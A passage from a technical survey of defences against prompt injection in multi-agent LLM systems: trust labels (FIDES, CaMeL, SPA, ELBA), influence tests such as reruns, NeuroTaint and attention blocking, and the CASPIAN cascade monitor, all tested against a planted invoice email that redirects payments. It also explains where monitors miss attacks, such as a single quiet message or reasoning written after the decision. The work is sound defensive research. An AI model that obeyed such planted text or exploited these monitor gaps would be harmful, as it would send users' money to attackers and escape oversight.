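2. The planner calls the mailbox tool. Software around the tool labels each field of the result separately, so the body of an email can be untrusted while the time the server received it is trusted.
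3. FIDES shows the planner any field that wouldn't lower the conversation's label. It stores the other fields as variables and shows the planner only their names, such as `#read_emails_0.body`.
4. If the planner needs something from the hidden text, it can send a question to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, with the label of the text it came from.
5. The planner proposes a bank transfer, with variable names in place of the amount and account number.
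6. FIDES replaces the names with the values and checks their labels, along with the label of the call itself. If the call breaks the policy for that tool, FIDES blocks it and tells the planner, which can continue with the rest of the task.

The planner can also open a variable and read it, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

This is useful for the invoice company because each argument is checked separately. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the message. Similarly, a bank transfer could require a trusted account but accept an untrusted amount. The arguments that may be untrusted then correspond to *D* in the definition of steering, the details that the low-trust agent may decide. Someone at the company still has to write that policy and label the fields of every tool.

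FIDES has one planner, so a company with several agents would need its message software to carry the labels between them. The coordinator would have to send variable names to the payments agent instead of a sentence containing the values. Costa and colleagues did not test FIDES with several agents.

### What hiding the text achieved

With its checks on, FIDES stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real. So did the simpler planner with one label for the whole conversation. FIDES's advantage is that it gets more work done, as the completion rates without any attack show:

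| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for the conversation, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the conversation, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Untrusted text hidden, no way to read it, with checks | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the planner with one label when both enforced their policies. With o1, a stronger model, the difference was 16 points. GPT-4o often confused variable names or called tools it didn't need, so some of the remaining loss should shrink as models improve. The rest won't, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES is designed to refuse that when the file is untrusted.

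The perfect security score was measured with labels that fitted the attacks exactly, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That is a fair way to compare planners, but no company knows in advance which fields an attacker will use. The checks themselves clearly matter, because with them off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the basic planner.

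AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases for all the planners and excluded them for several reasons. In some, the software had blocked the harmful call. In others, the planted text changed what the agent wrote without changing which tools it used or leaking anything secret. Excluding cases where only the text changed makes sense if the aim is to protect the plan, but a changed sentence can be serious when another agent acts on it. For example, if a malicious email causes one digit in a summary to change, money may go to the wrong place even though the plan is unchanged.

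### Why a fixed plan isn't enough

The separate model in FIDES follows a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, the system that Ji and colleagues attacked with a false ID, extends this pattern. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the system reads any outside text, so nothing in an email can add a step or change the order.

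But the email can still supply a value. The plan for an invoice might be to open the email, extract the account number and amount, and make the transfer. If the email gives the thief's account number, every step runs as planned and the thief gets the money. The email needn't contain any instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing, and the quarantined model could extract both values correctly.

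CaMeL defends against this by recording where each value came from and who may receive it. A policy for each tool can require an argument to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang point out that security then depends on people writing the right policy for every tool. Even a correct policy can be too strict. In Ji and colleagues' attack, the homeowner had asked the system to find the daughter's ID in a message. A rule against IDs from messages would have stopped the attacker, but it would also have blocked the daughter's ID. The system needs a way to establish that the ID is hers.

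### Raising a label after a check

Endorsement means deliberately raising a value's trust label after checking the value. The invoice company can check the account number in the email against the supplier register. If the two match, the software can label the number as trusted; otherwise, someone phones the supplier.

The company could also skip the emailed number and look the account up in the register by the supplier's name. FIDES would still label the result as untrusted, because it gives a tool's result the lowest trust level among the tool's data and its arguments. The register is reliable, but the supplier's name came from the email. The rule is strict but reasonable, because whoever wrote the email chose which supplier's account the tool returned.

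To pay anyone, the company must decide that every account in the register is an acceptable destination, and endorse the result of the lookup for that purpose. A fake invoice in a real supplier's name could still make the company pay 8,400 euros, but the money would go to the real supplier, who can return it. This is probably the best result available without checking that the company ordered the goods.

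FIDES can also endorse a value based on how much information it can contain. The planner can require the separate model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one option from a list. The label records the format, and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. For example, the planner could ask whether an email requests a meeting, see only the answer, and then pass the details to the calendar as a hidden variable.

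A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for an injected instruction, but an attacker may still be able to control the decision. If the question is whether to approve a job applicant, the attacker only needs the answer to be yes. Similarly, a thief's account number can be in the correct format. A fixed format therefore protects the planner from injected instructions, but the company still has to decide whether it can rely on the answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well it works.

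SPA has no such exception. The quarantined model's answer always keeps the trust level of what it read, so rewriting an untrusted email can't turn it into a trusted summary. *APPA* (2026) describes a compromise in which an operation called a cast can give a value a definite label, but the system first checks that label against a ceiling declared in advance. This prevents an unvetted classifier from labeling an attacker's text as trustworthy.

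People can endorse values too. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, the planner tracks its own label and can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. This is more flexible than a fixed check, but it takes the user's time and works only if the user looks carefully. A clerk can make a useful decision if the request shows the new account number beside the one in the register, but probably not if it only says "trust this email".

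A digital signature doesn't make data trustworthy either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, warns that authentication shows where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct. A thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send the bogus invoice from the supplier's real address.

### Letting the reader keep its tools

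A quarantined model with no tools can summarise an email but can't look anything up while reading it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets a sub-agent keep its tools and restricts them according to what the sub-agent has read.

In the ELBA system, an agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a programming language with strict types. A type describes what kind of value something is, and in Haskell it also shows what effects a program can have, such as writing a file. Haskell's type checker rejects a program before it runs if the program could do something its type doesn't allow. The agent can then try again.

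One of their examples is an agent that compiles bibliographies and must not invent entries. The tool that writes to the file accepts only values of a type called `Trusted`, and the only way to get one is to fetch an entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but it can't make a trusted one from its own text. The invoice company could similarly define a type for verified accounts that only the register could produce, and make the bank transfer tool require it. An account number copied from an email would then fail the type check before the program ran.

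This is endorsement built into the tools. The type guarantees that the account came from the register, but an outsider may still have influenced which account the agent looked up.

ELBA handles untrusted text with an existing library for information-flow control. The main agent starts a sub-agent in a separate compartment with its own label. When the sub-agent reads a web page, its label drops, and it loses access to any tool that requires more trust than the page has, but keeps the others. Its answer returns to the main agent as a sealed, labelled value, which the main agent can pass to a tool without reading. The main agent keeps its own label unless it opens the value.

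Zhou and colleagues used this to enforce a version of David C's rule of thumb, which ties a model's privileges to the author of the text it reads. The drop in privileges stays inside the sub-agent's compartment and doesn't spread down the chain, so the main agent keeps its own privileges.

They tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models. All four resisted all 105 standard attacks even without any policies, so the benchmark could not be used to test whether the policies worked. The team therefore assumed the attacks would succeed. Whenever a sub-agent read planted text, the test software replaced the sub-agent's whole prompt with that text, so the attacker's instructions became its task.

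| Model | Attacks that succeeded without policies | Attacks that succeeded with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

This is a better test of labels than AgentDojo alone because the result doesn't depend on how easily an attacker can fool the model. It also shows that the policies prevented between a third and almost half of the work that the agents otherwise completed under attack. Zhou and colleagues report that ELBA still completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. However, the Slack collection has only 21 user tasks and includes no bank transfers.

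Whether trust labels are worth their drawbacks depends on how well a company's agents would resist attacks without them and how much harm a successful attack could do. If current models already resist the usual attacks, a company that uses agents to sort chat messages may reasonably decide to do without labels. A company whose agents can empty its bank account has more reason to assume that someone will eventually find an attack that works.

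### Keeping the label until Tuesday

A value also has to keep its label when an agent saves it, as the shared notes in the invoice example showed. Girrens and Wang built SPA for a very similar case. On Monday, a user asks an agent to find an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description. When Tuesday's request arrives, the planner sees only the description, such as "payment details from the invoice". The planner can plan a payment from this without reading the stored text, so an instruction hidden in that text can't affect the plan. When the plan retrieves the value, SPA restores Monday's label along with it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) likewise argues that the marks on sensitive data must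 persist across sessions.

SPA checks the whole plan before it runs any tool. To cover the implicit flows that Denning described, it also labels the program's current position, a method she credits to Fenton. If a plan pays an invoice only when the email calls it overdue, everything inside that branch takes on the email's trust level, so SPA rejects the payment even if all of its arguments are trusted. SPA doesn't tell the planner why it rejected a plan or let it try again, so the planner can't adjust a bad plan until it passes.

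Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. They also rewrote AgentDojo's 97 tasks as conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results.

| Test | Measure | Labels off | Labels on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Tasks completed | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Single requests | Attacks that succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Tasks completed | 62.5% | 35.3% |
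| Several requests | Attacks that succeeded | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the protection in these tests came from planning before reading anything. On single requests, only four of 949 attacks got past the fixed plan. Adding the labels stopped those four but also reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. AgentDojo is a weak test of the labels, because its attacks mostly try to give the agent new instructions, which a fixed plan already prevents. Few of them supply a false value for a step the user requested. All four successful attacks came from one banking task. The task with the same number in Costa and colleagues' tests involves scheduling a transaction after reading a file, where a fixed plan offers no protection.

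The tests also provide little evidence about delayed attacks. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded when Girrens and Wang let later planners read the stored values, but they acknowledge that the attacks weren't designed to exploit memory. In the travel tasks with labels on, AgentDojo counted two attacks against SPA as successful, but both were scoring errors because SPA had rejected the plans.

SPA loses so much work partly because it sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's arguments. An untrusted amount would block an invoice payment even if the account came straight from the register. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, and allowing endorsement after an explicit check, all of which would also help the invoice company. They haven't yet measured how much of the lost work these changes would recover.

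### Labels inside a language model

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA all keep untrusted text away from the planner, because once the planner reads it, nobody can tell exactly which parts of the planner's output depend on it. Suppose the coordinator reads the clerk's request, an entry in the supplier register and an outside email, then writes the payments agent a one-line task. The account number in the task might come from the register or the email. If both contain the same number, even a search for matching text can't show which one the coordinator used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, software can only assume that the output depends on everything the model read.

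That assumption is safe, but it brings back label creep. The alternative is to label only what seems to have come from an untrusted source, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when models paraphrase, combine and rewrite what they read. It is also unclear how large a piece of text should get its own label. A single word is usually too small to have a meaningful source, while a whole message may contain both the amount and the account number.

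*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three lines of research. The first is labels that express how much an output depends on each source, not only whether it might depend on it. The second is removing or changing a source to see how the model's choice of action changes. The third is tracing the information through the model's internal workings. None of these yet gives the kind of guarantee that comes from never showing the planner the email.

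Some partial methods exist. Costa and colleagues mention one that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that it can carry a less restrictive label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's records afterwards, detects flows from untrusted sources to privileged actions much better than FIDES. Both methods need evidence that a particular message affected what the agent did, which a label alone can't provide.

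## Measuring whether a message changed a decision

The most direct way to find out whether a message changed an agent's action is to rerun the agent without the message and keep everything else it read the same, including its instructions, the user's request and the tool results. The tester should replay the tool results from the log, because an agent with working tools would repeat real actions, such as paying an invoice, in every rerun. Asking the agent what influenced it would be easier, but agents often leave out influences when they answer.

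### The rerun test

In the invoice fraud, a tester would take everything the payments agent had read and replace the sentence about the supplier's new account number with neutral text. Suppose the agent pays the new account in 90 of 100 runs with the original sentence and in 2 of 100 without it, perhaps because it sometimes asks the reader for the details again. The influence of the sentence *m* on the action *a* is the difference between the two probabilities:

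*P*(*a* | *m*, *C*) − *P*(*a* | *m*<sub>0</sub>, *C*) = 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the neutral text and *C* is everything else the agent read.

A language model can act differently each time it reads the same text, so a single rerun proves little. A dozen runs of each version would reveal a difference as large as this one, but telling a probability of 0.05 from 0.08 would take about a thousand. Testers who can read the model's probabilities directly need far fewer runs.

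Replacing the whole report would be a less useful test, because without an amount the agent would probably pay nobody. That result would show only that the report affected the decision, as it should. Steering concerns the details that the reader isn't allowed to decide, so the tester should change one of those and keep the rest of the report the same.

The result also depends on the neutral text that replaces the message, which should have no bearing on the decision. For example, telling the payments agent that the supplier's account is unchanged would push it towards the register, and the test would then compare two influences instead of measuring one. *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how messages between agents correct or spread errors, and either left a message out or shuffled its tokens. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and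 colleagues, 2026) studied agents that debate questions, and used filler of the same length that repeats one harmless sentence.

### When either message is enough

In the log of the invoice fraud, the reader sent the new account number to the coordinator and also saved it in the shared notes. If the payments agent reads both, either copy may be enough to make it pay the thief. With invented numbers again, the reruns might look like this:

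| Account number in the task | Account number in the shared notes | Probability of paying the new account |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.90 |
| Neutral text | Original | 0.89 |
| Original | Neutral text | 0.90 |
| Neutral text | Neutral text | 0.02 |

A tester who replaced one copy at a time would find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that neither copy mattered. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause.

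Testing every combination of messages solves the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional message. Three messages require eight versions of the input, and ten require 1,024. Meng and colleagues run the receiver on every combination, but only to train a system that picks which messages an agent should read.

To test for steering, it should be enough to replace everything from low-trust sources at once, which needs only one extra version. The provenance record shows that both copies of the account number came from the email, so the tester would replace both and see the probability fall to 0.02. The test doesn't show which copy changed the decision, but the company doesn't need to know that to stop the payment. If the register also contained the new number, because someone had already phoned the supplier, the agent would still pay the new account after the replacement.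 That would be the right test result, since the outsider's text had changed nothing.

The effects of parts of a single message can overlap too. Batra and colleagues showed models another agent's answer, its reasoning, or both, and measured how far each moved the model towards that answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning added up to roughly the effect of showing both. On Gemma-4-E4B they added up to more, as they would if the two parts partly duplicated each other. On Llama-3.1-8B they added up to less, so the two parts reinforced each other. It therefore isn't always possible to say what percentage of a decision each part of a message caused.

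### Comparing texts before predicting a rerun

Rerunning every decision would be expensive in a busy system. NeuroTaint, the auditing tool that Cai and three co-authors presented in *Ghost in the Agent* in April 2026, tries cheaper evidence first. It examines the log after a run and builds a graph of tool calls and memory, which it keeps between sessions. For each privileged action, it finds the untrusted sources with a path to that action and compares their text with the action's arguments. The comparison has four tiers:

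| Tier | What NeuroTaint looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random marker that it added to the source text | Sources it can't alter, such as live web pages |
| 2 | A sequence that both texts share, even with gaps | Complete rewrites |
| 3 | Similar meaning, measured by turning each text into a list of numbers | A short passage in a long document |
| 4 | Similar meaning, a few sentences at a time | Influence that leaves no trace in the arguments |

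A match in any tier shows that content probably travelled from the source to the action, but not that the agent would have acted differently without that source. If an email and the supplier register contain the same account number, NeuroTaint may match the payment to the email even though the agent took the number from the register.

If all four tiers find nothing, NeuroTaint uses a language model as a judge to look for implicit flows, such as the final reminder that makes the payments agent pay early without contributing any text to the payment. The judge receives the agent's history and a copy that replaces the email with a placeholder, such as a note that the search found nothing. It then predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call.

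The judge predicts what a rerun would show. One worked example in the paper describes querying the agent again, but under the published prompt the judge only says what the agent would do. The judge also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, which Cai and colleagues warn is self-reported and not a calibrated probability. Answers given with a confidence of 0.9 may be right much less than nine times in ten, so a company should check the scores against real reruns before using them as a threshold for blocking payments.

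NeuroTaint replaces sources one at a time, so the judge could miss the influence of two sources when either alone would have led to the same decision. The text comparisons reduce this problem when the harmful detail, such as an account number, appears in the action itself. Two emails that each make a payment seem urgent would be harder to catch.

### NeuroTaint's results by type of flow

The team tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, its own collection of 400 scenarios in 20 kits for building agents. Half of the scenarios were designed so that untrusted text would affect a privileged action. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of those 200, along with 16 of the others. These are the main groups, with FIDES, the label-based planner from Microsoft, for comparison:

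| Type of flow | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text copied into the action | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text rewritten over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Text passed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Decision changed, no text copied | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No influence, source and action both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No influence, same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
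| No influence, model could know the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The result of 28 out of 30 is encouraging for groups of agents, but the team pooled flows between agents with flows between sessions, so it isn't clear how many of them involved two agents. The comparison with FIDES is also a little unfair, because FIDES treats a path from an untrusted source as reason enough to block an action, so it flags many paths where the source had no influence.

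NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic. That is a small sample, but a company would meet cases like these every day. An agent that writes about a supplier will produce text similar to the supplier's emails, whether or not it relied on them.

The scenario labels record what the designers intended, which isn't always what happened. When the team switched the agents from GPT-4.1-mini to Claude Opus 4.6, the share of influence scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached the action, but those scenarios still counted as misses. The judge's score of 37 out of 40 has the reverse problem. It can include credit for matching a wrong label, because it measures agreement with the designers rather than with actual reruns. Rerunning those 40 scenarios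 with the source replaced would be a better check.

The team also had a second model decide which flagged actions to block. With Claude Opus 4.6, the combined system blocked 179 of the 200 intended flows and no others, compared with 126 blocked using GPT-4.1-mini. This removes the false alarms, but the second model judges whether an action looks unsafe, not whether anyone authorised the influence behind it. It could therefore miss a payment to a thief's account, which looks much like any other payment.

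### Copying a message's effect inside the receiver

When researchers can open up the receiving model, they can also find where a message has its effect. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which carry information towards the answer. Meng and colleagues use them in a test with three runs:

1. The receiver reads the original message, and the researchers record its activations and how likely it considers each answer.
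2. The receiver reads the same input with the message removed or shuffled, and the researchers record the likelihoods again.
3. The researchers repeat the second run, but replace selected activations with those from the first. These belong to tokens after the message, whose text is the same in every run.

If the third run gives the same answer as the first, the copied activations were enough to reproduce the message's effect without the receiver reading the message. The team measures this with a recovery ratio, the average effect of the copied activations divided by the average effect of the message. Each effect is the change in how strongly the receiver prefers one answer over another.

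In tests with Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B on the 2Wiki question set, copying the activations from a message reproduced over 96% of the changes in answers that the message had caused. Copying activations from a different message still reproduced 41% of the changes in Gemma and 55% in Qwen, possibly because reading any message at all changes some answers. The gap shows that much of the copied content was specific to one message.

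In the invoice case, the test could show whether the bogus account number had changed the payments agent's internal state in a way that led to the payment, but not that the reader lacked the authority to make that change. The small models in these experiments also answered questions and didn't use tools. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't read or replace its activations.

### Blocking a message instead of deleting it

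Batra and colleagues leave the message in place but prevent the receiver from reading it. In most language models, each token draws information from earlier tokens through attention. They block attention from every later token to the message, so those tokens can't draw information from it.

The team first measures how strongly the receiver prefers the other agent's answer *Y* to its own earlier answer *X*:

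margin = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*)

It then compares the effect of blocking with the effect of replacing the message with filler:

share removed = (margin with message − margin with blocking) / (margin with message − margin with filler)

| Model | Layers where the block works | Share of influence removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 32 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 132% | 122% to 144% |
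| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 of 42 | 117% | 111% to 123% |

A share above 100% means blocking the message moved the receiver further from the other agent's answer than filler did. If the margin is 3.0 with the message, 1.0 with filler and 0.4 with blocking, the share is (3.0 − 0.4) / (3.0 − 1.0), or 130%. Batra and colleagues read such figures as "all of the effect", which is sensible because blocking cannot remove more influence than the message had. The excess may come from the filler, which the receiver can still read and may be slightly affected by. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in its training.

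In Qwen, the other 24 layers don't use ordinary attention. They keep a running summary of everything the model has read, which the block doesn't affect. About a fifth of the influence remained, and the team attributes this to the summary. Anyone trying to stop steering by blocking attention would therefore have to know the receiver's design in detail.

Batra and colleagues also made the models answer immediately, before writing any reasoning. When an agent later changed its answer after reading what other agents had written, its immediate answer already matched the new one 65% of the time on Qwen, 52% on Llama and 49% on Gemma. When agents changed their answers after simply thinking again, the rates were 22%, 35% and 13%. A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of outside influence may therefore be reading an explanation of a decision the agent had already made.

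The same experiments partly show whether it helps to tell an agent how reliable a sender is. The team kept a message the same but described its sender as having a strong, poor or unknown track record. Compared with no description, calling the sender a professor with a poor record reduced the odds that the receiver would prefer the sender's answer by about 18% on Qwen and just over 60% on the other two models. Warning these models that a sender is unreliable weakens its influence but doesn't eliminate it. The team varied the sender's reputation rather than its permissions, so the experiments didn't test the effect of a lower rank.

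### Estimating influence while agents work

All of these tests need a completed log or extra runs, but *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence as messages arrive. It was designed to detect cascades, in which a false or hostile message grows stronger as it spreads from agent to agent.

CASPIAN uses conditional transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts. For a sender *i*, a receiver *j* and a turn *t*, the influence is

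*a<sub>ij</sub>*(*t*) = MI(*u<sub>i→j</sub>*(*t*); *v<sub>i→j</sub>*(*t*) | *h<sub>j</sub>*(*t* − 1))

where *u* represents what the sender did, *v* what the receiver did, and *h* the receiver's history up to the previous turn. MI is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about *v* from learning *u* when *h* is already known. If the payments agent pays the same ten suppliers every Monday, a message asking it to do so adds little to the prediction and gets a low score. A payment that its past didn't predict can get a high one, if the sender's activity helps to explain it.

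CASPIAN converts each event into a short list of numbers, predicts the receiver's behaviour from a running average of its past, and measures how closely the unexplained part follows the sender's activity. It needs no extra calls to a language model. It does this separately for four channels:

- **Communication:** messages between agents.
- **Memory:** text that one agent stores and another reads.
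- **Tools:** calls, arguments and results that affect other agents.
- **Execution:** response times, tokens used, errors and whether a task finished.

The scores from all four channels go into an influence matrix, a table with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. CASPIAN then scales each entry to prevent the busiest agents from dominating:

*Ã<sub>ij</sub>* = *A<sub>ij</sub>* / √(*r<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>*)

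Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is all the influence that *i* sends out and *c<sub>j</sub>* is all the influence that *j* receives. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

### When CASPIAN raises an alarm

CASPIAN summarises the scaled matrix by its two largest singular values, *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub>. They measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence moves through the group. In ordinary work, according to Venkatesh and colleagues, one pattern clearly dominates. In a cascade, influence grows and the second pattern catches up. CASPIAN starts watching when three things happen in the same turn:

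- *λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> rises.
- *λ*<sub>1</sub> rises.
- The gap between them, 1 − *λ*<sub>2</sub>/*λ*<sub>1</sub>, shrinks.

CASPIAN raises an alarm immediately if two further conditions hold. First, there must be a route through the group whose weakest link at least equals a weighted average of all the links. Second, there must be either a sudden change in the ratio *λ*<sub>2</sub>/*λ*<sub>1</sub> or influence spread over several channels. Otherwise, CASPIAN divides 1 by the gap, rounds up, and waits that many turns. It then raises an alarm if the three watching conditions held for at least half of those turns and at least one turn had a sudden change in the ratio or influence spread over several channels.

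As the formulas define them, two of these checks are weaker than they look. A change counts as sudden if its size relative to the old ratio exceeds its absolute size. Since the ratio never exceeds 1, this is true whenever the gap shrinks, which CASPIAN already requires. The route check also seems to allow a route with a single link, so the strongest link in a group could pass on its own, since it can't be weaker than the average. The published results do change when the team leaves out either check, so the team's code may differ from the formulas.

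### How well CASPIAN detects cascades

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in four multi-agent frameworks. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless runs caused a false alarm, it detected 79.0% of attacks. It raised an alarm within five turns of the attack in 74.3% of cases. When it was given only the messages between agents, detection fell to 61.2%, which supports logging memory, tool calls and run times as well.

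On AutoGen, one of the four kits, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks, compared with 71.3% for a language model that read the full log and 64.5% for the best graph-based anomaly detector. It correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the kit and the collection of attacks. This took 1.5 to 2.7 turns on average.

CASPIAN added 84 to 287 milliseconds to turns that took 13 to 30 seconds, always less than 1% of the turn's duration. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. At the tested threshold, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day and one attack would get about 50 false alarms a day and have a roughly four-in-five chance of catching the attack.

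### Common causes and quiet messages

CASPIAN measures predictive dependence, although its name refers to causal monitoring. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, explaining that the method doesn't intervene to see what would have happened otherwise. Two agents can therefore appear to influence each other when something else affects both. If the clerk asks the invoice reader and the payments agent to hurry at the end of the month, the reader's activity will help predict the payments agent's, even if neither reads anything from the other. A slow server could create a similar false link through the execution channel. Accounting for the receiver's history removes some of these false links, but not those that come from a new event.

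CASPIAN also looks for influence that spreads, and the invoice fraud hardly spreads at all. Suppose the coordinator sends tasks to the reader and the payments agent, the reader reports back, and there are no shared notes. The scores below are invented:

| Link | Ordinary day, raw | Ordinary day, scaled | Day of the fraud, raw | Day of the fraud, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader → coordinator | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
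| Coordinator → reader | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Coordinator → payments agent | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The raw influence on the payments agent quadruples, but both singular values of the scaled matrix are 1 on both days. The reader writes only to the coordinator, which receives messages from no other agent, so scaling always sets that link to 1. The alarm has no growth to detect, however strong the message is. A larger group with more links would behave differently, but the alarm could still miss one quiet message to a privileged agent.

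The raw scores might not rise much either. CASPIAN represents a message by its general meaning, which is reasonable for detecting arguments that spread through a group but poor for detecting a changed digit. Two reports that differ only in the account number may have almost identical representations.

### Adding trust levels to the matrix

CASPIAN has no trust levels, so it treats influence from a clerk's trusted assistant the same as influence from an agent that reads strangers' email. Adding trust levels would be simple in principle. What follows is an inference from the matrix's design, not a result from CASPIAN's tests.

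Give each agent a trust level, such as 0 for the invoice reader and 1 for the coordinator and the payments agent. Then keep only the entries in which influence runs from a lower level to a higher one:

*S<sub>ij</sub>* = *A<sub>ij</sub>* if trust(*i*) < trust(*j*), and 0 otherwise

Of the three links in the example, only the one from the reader to the coordinator remains, with a raw score of 0.90. The raw matrix is the better starting point because scaling hides the change.

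This rule still misses the step that leads to the payment, because the coordinator and the payments agent have the same trust level. A more useful score would follow every route from a low-trust agent to a privileged one and rate each route by its weakest link. In the example, that score rises from 0.20 on an ordinary day to 0.80 on the day of the fraud. CASPIAN already has a weakest-link calculation that someone could adapt.

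The score would also rise for some genuine invoices, because the reader is supposed to influence the amount and the matrix has one entry for each pair of agents, not one for each detail. A company could use a high score to select payments for review, but not as proof of steering.

### Which tests can run before the payment

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Use before an action |
|---|---|---|---|
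| Rerun test | The receiver's full input and a way to run it again | At least one extra run, and usually several | Possible if software holds the action until the reruns finish |
| NeuroTaint | A log of tool calls, memory and reasoning | 0.25 seconds per run on average, plus about 457 tokens for each question to the judge | Designed for use afterwards |
| Activation replacement | The model's activations | Three runs for each message | Mainly a research tool |
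| Attention blocking | The model's attention layers | Several runs for each message | Mainly a research tool |
| CASPIAN | Live logs of all four channels | Less than 1% extra time per turn | Possible, but the alarm can take several turns |

CASPIAN's delay is a serious problem for payments. The invoice fraud takes five messages and three tool calls, so an alarm raised within five turns may arrive after the money has gone. A rerun is slower to compute, but it can finish before the money is sent because the company decides when to release the payment. A few minutes' delay matters little for an invoice due next week, but it would be too long for an agent that answers customers in a chat.

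A company with a reliable supplier register shouldn't need any of these methods to protect the destination account, because checking the account number against the register is faster and gives a definite answer. Rerunning a decision makes more sense when there is no register to consult, such as when an agent chooses which support tickets to escalate or which supplier to recommend. The company could hold the decision, rerun it with all outside content replaced, and ask a person to review it only if the result changes.

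## Spotting compromised agents and scoring their trustworthiness

Rerunning a decision tests one message at a time. Several other systems try to identify the agent that sends the bad messages, so that the rest of the group can ignore it. Some look for an agent that stands out from the others in a conversation. Others keep a score for each agent and raise or lower it depending on how well the agent behaves.

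### Finding the agent that stands out

A detector that compares agents starts with a graph of who can write to whom. It converts what each agent wrote into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A graph neural network, which combines each node's information with its neighbours', then gives every agent a suspicion score. The detector cuts the channels to and from the agents with the highest scores. SentinelAgent uses a language model instead of a graph neural network to judge its graph.

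G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, learns from conversations that people have labelled as normal or attacked. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that this makes it less suited to attacks unlike those in its training data. Their own detector, XG-Guard, trains only on conversations without attacks and looks for agents that stray from the topic:

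1. It makes one vector for an agent's whole response and one for each token, because an attack may hide in a few words.
2. The network mixes in the neighbours' vectors, then adds the agent's own vector again so that the neighbours don't drown it out.
3. XG-Guard averages the vectors of all the agents to get the theme of the conversation.
4. It measures each agent's distance from the theme, both for whole responses and for tokens, and combines the two distances into a score.

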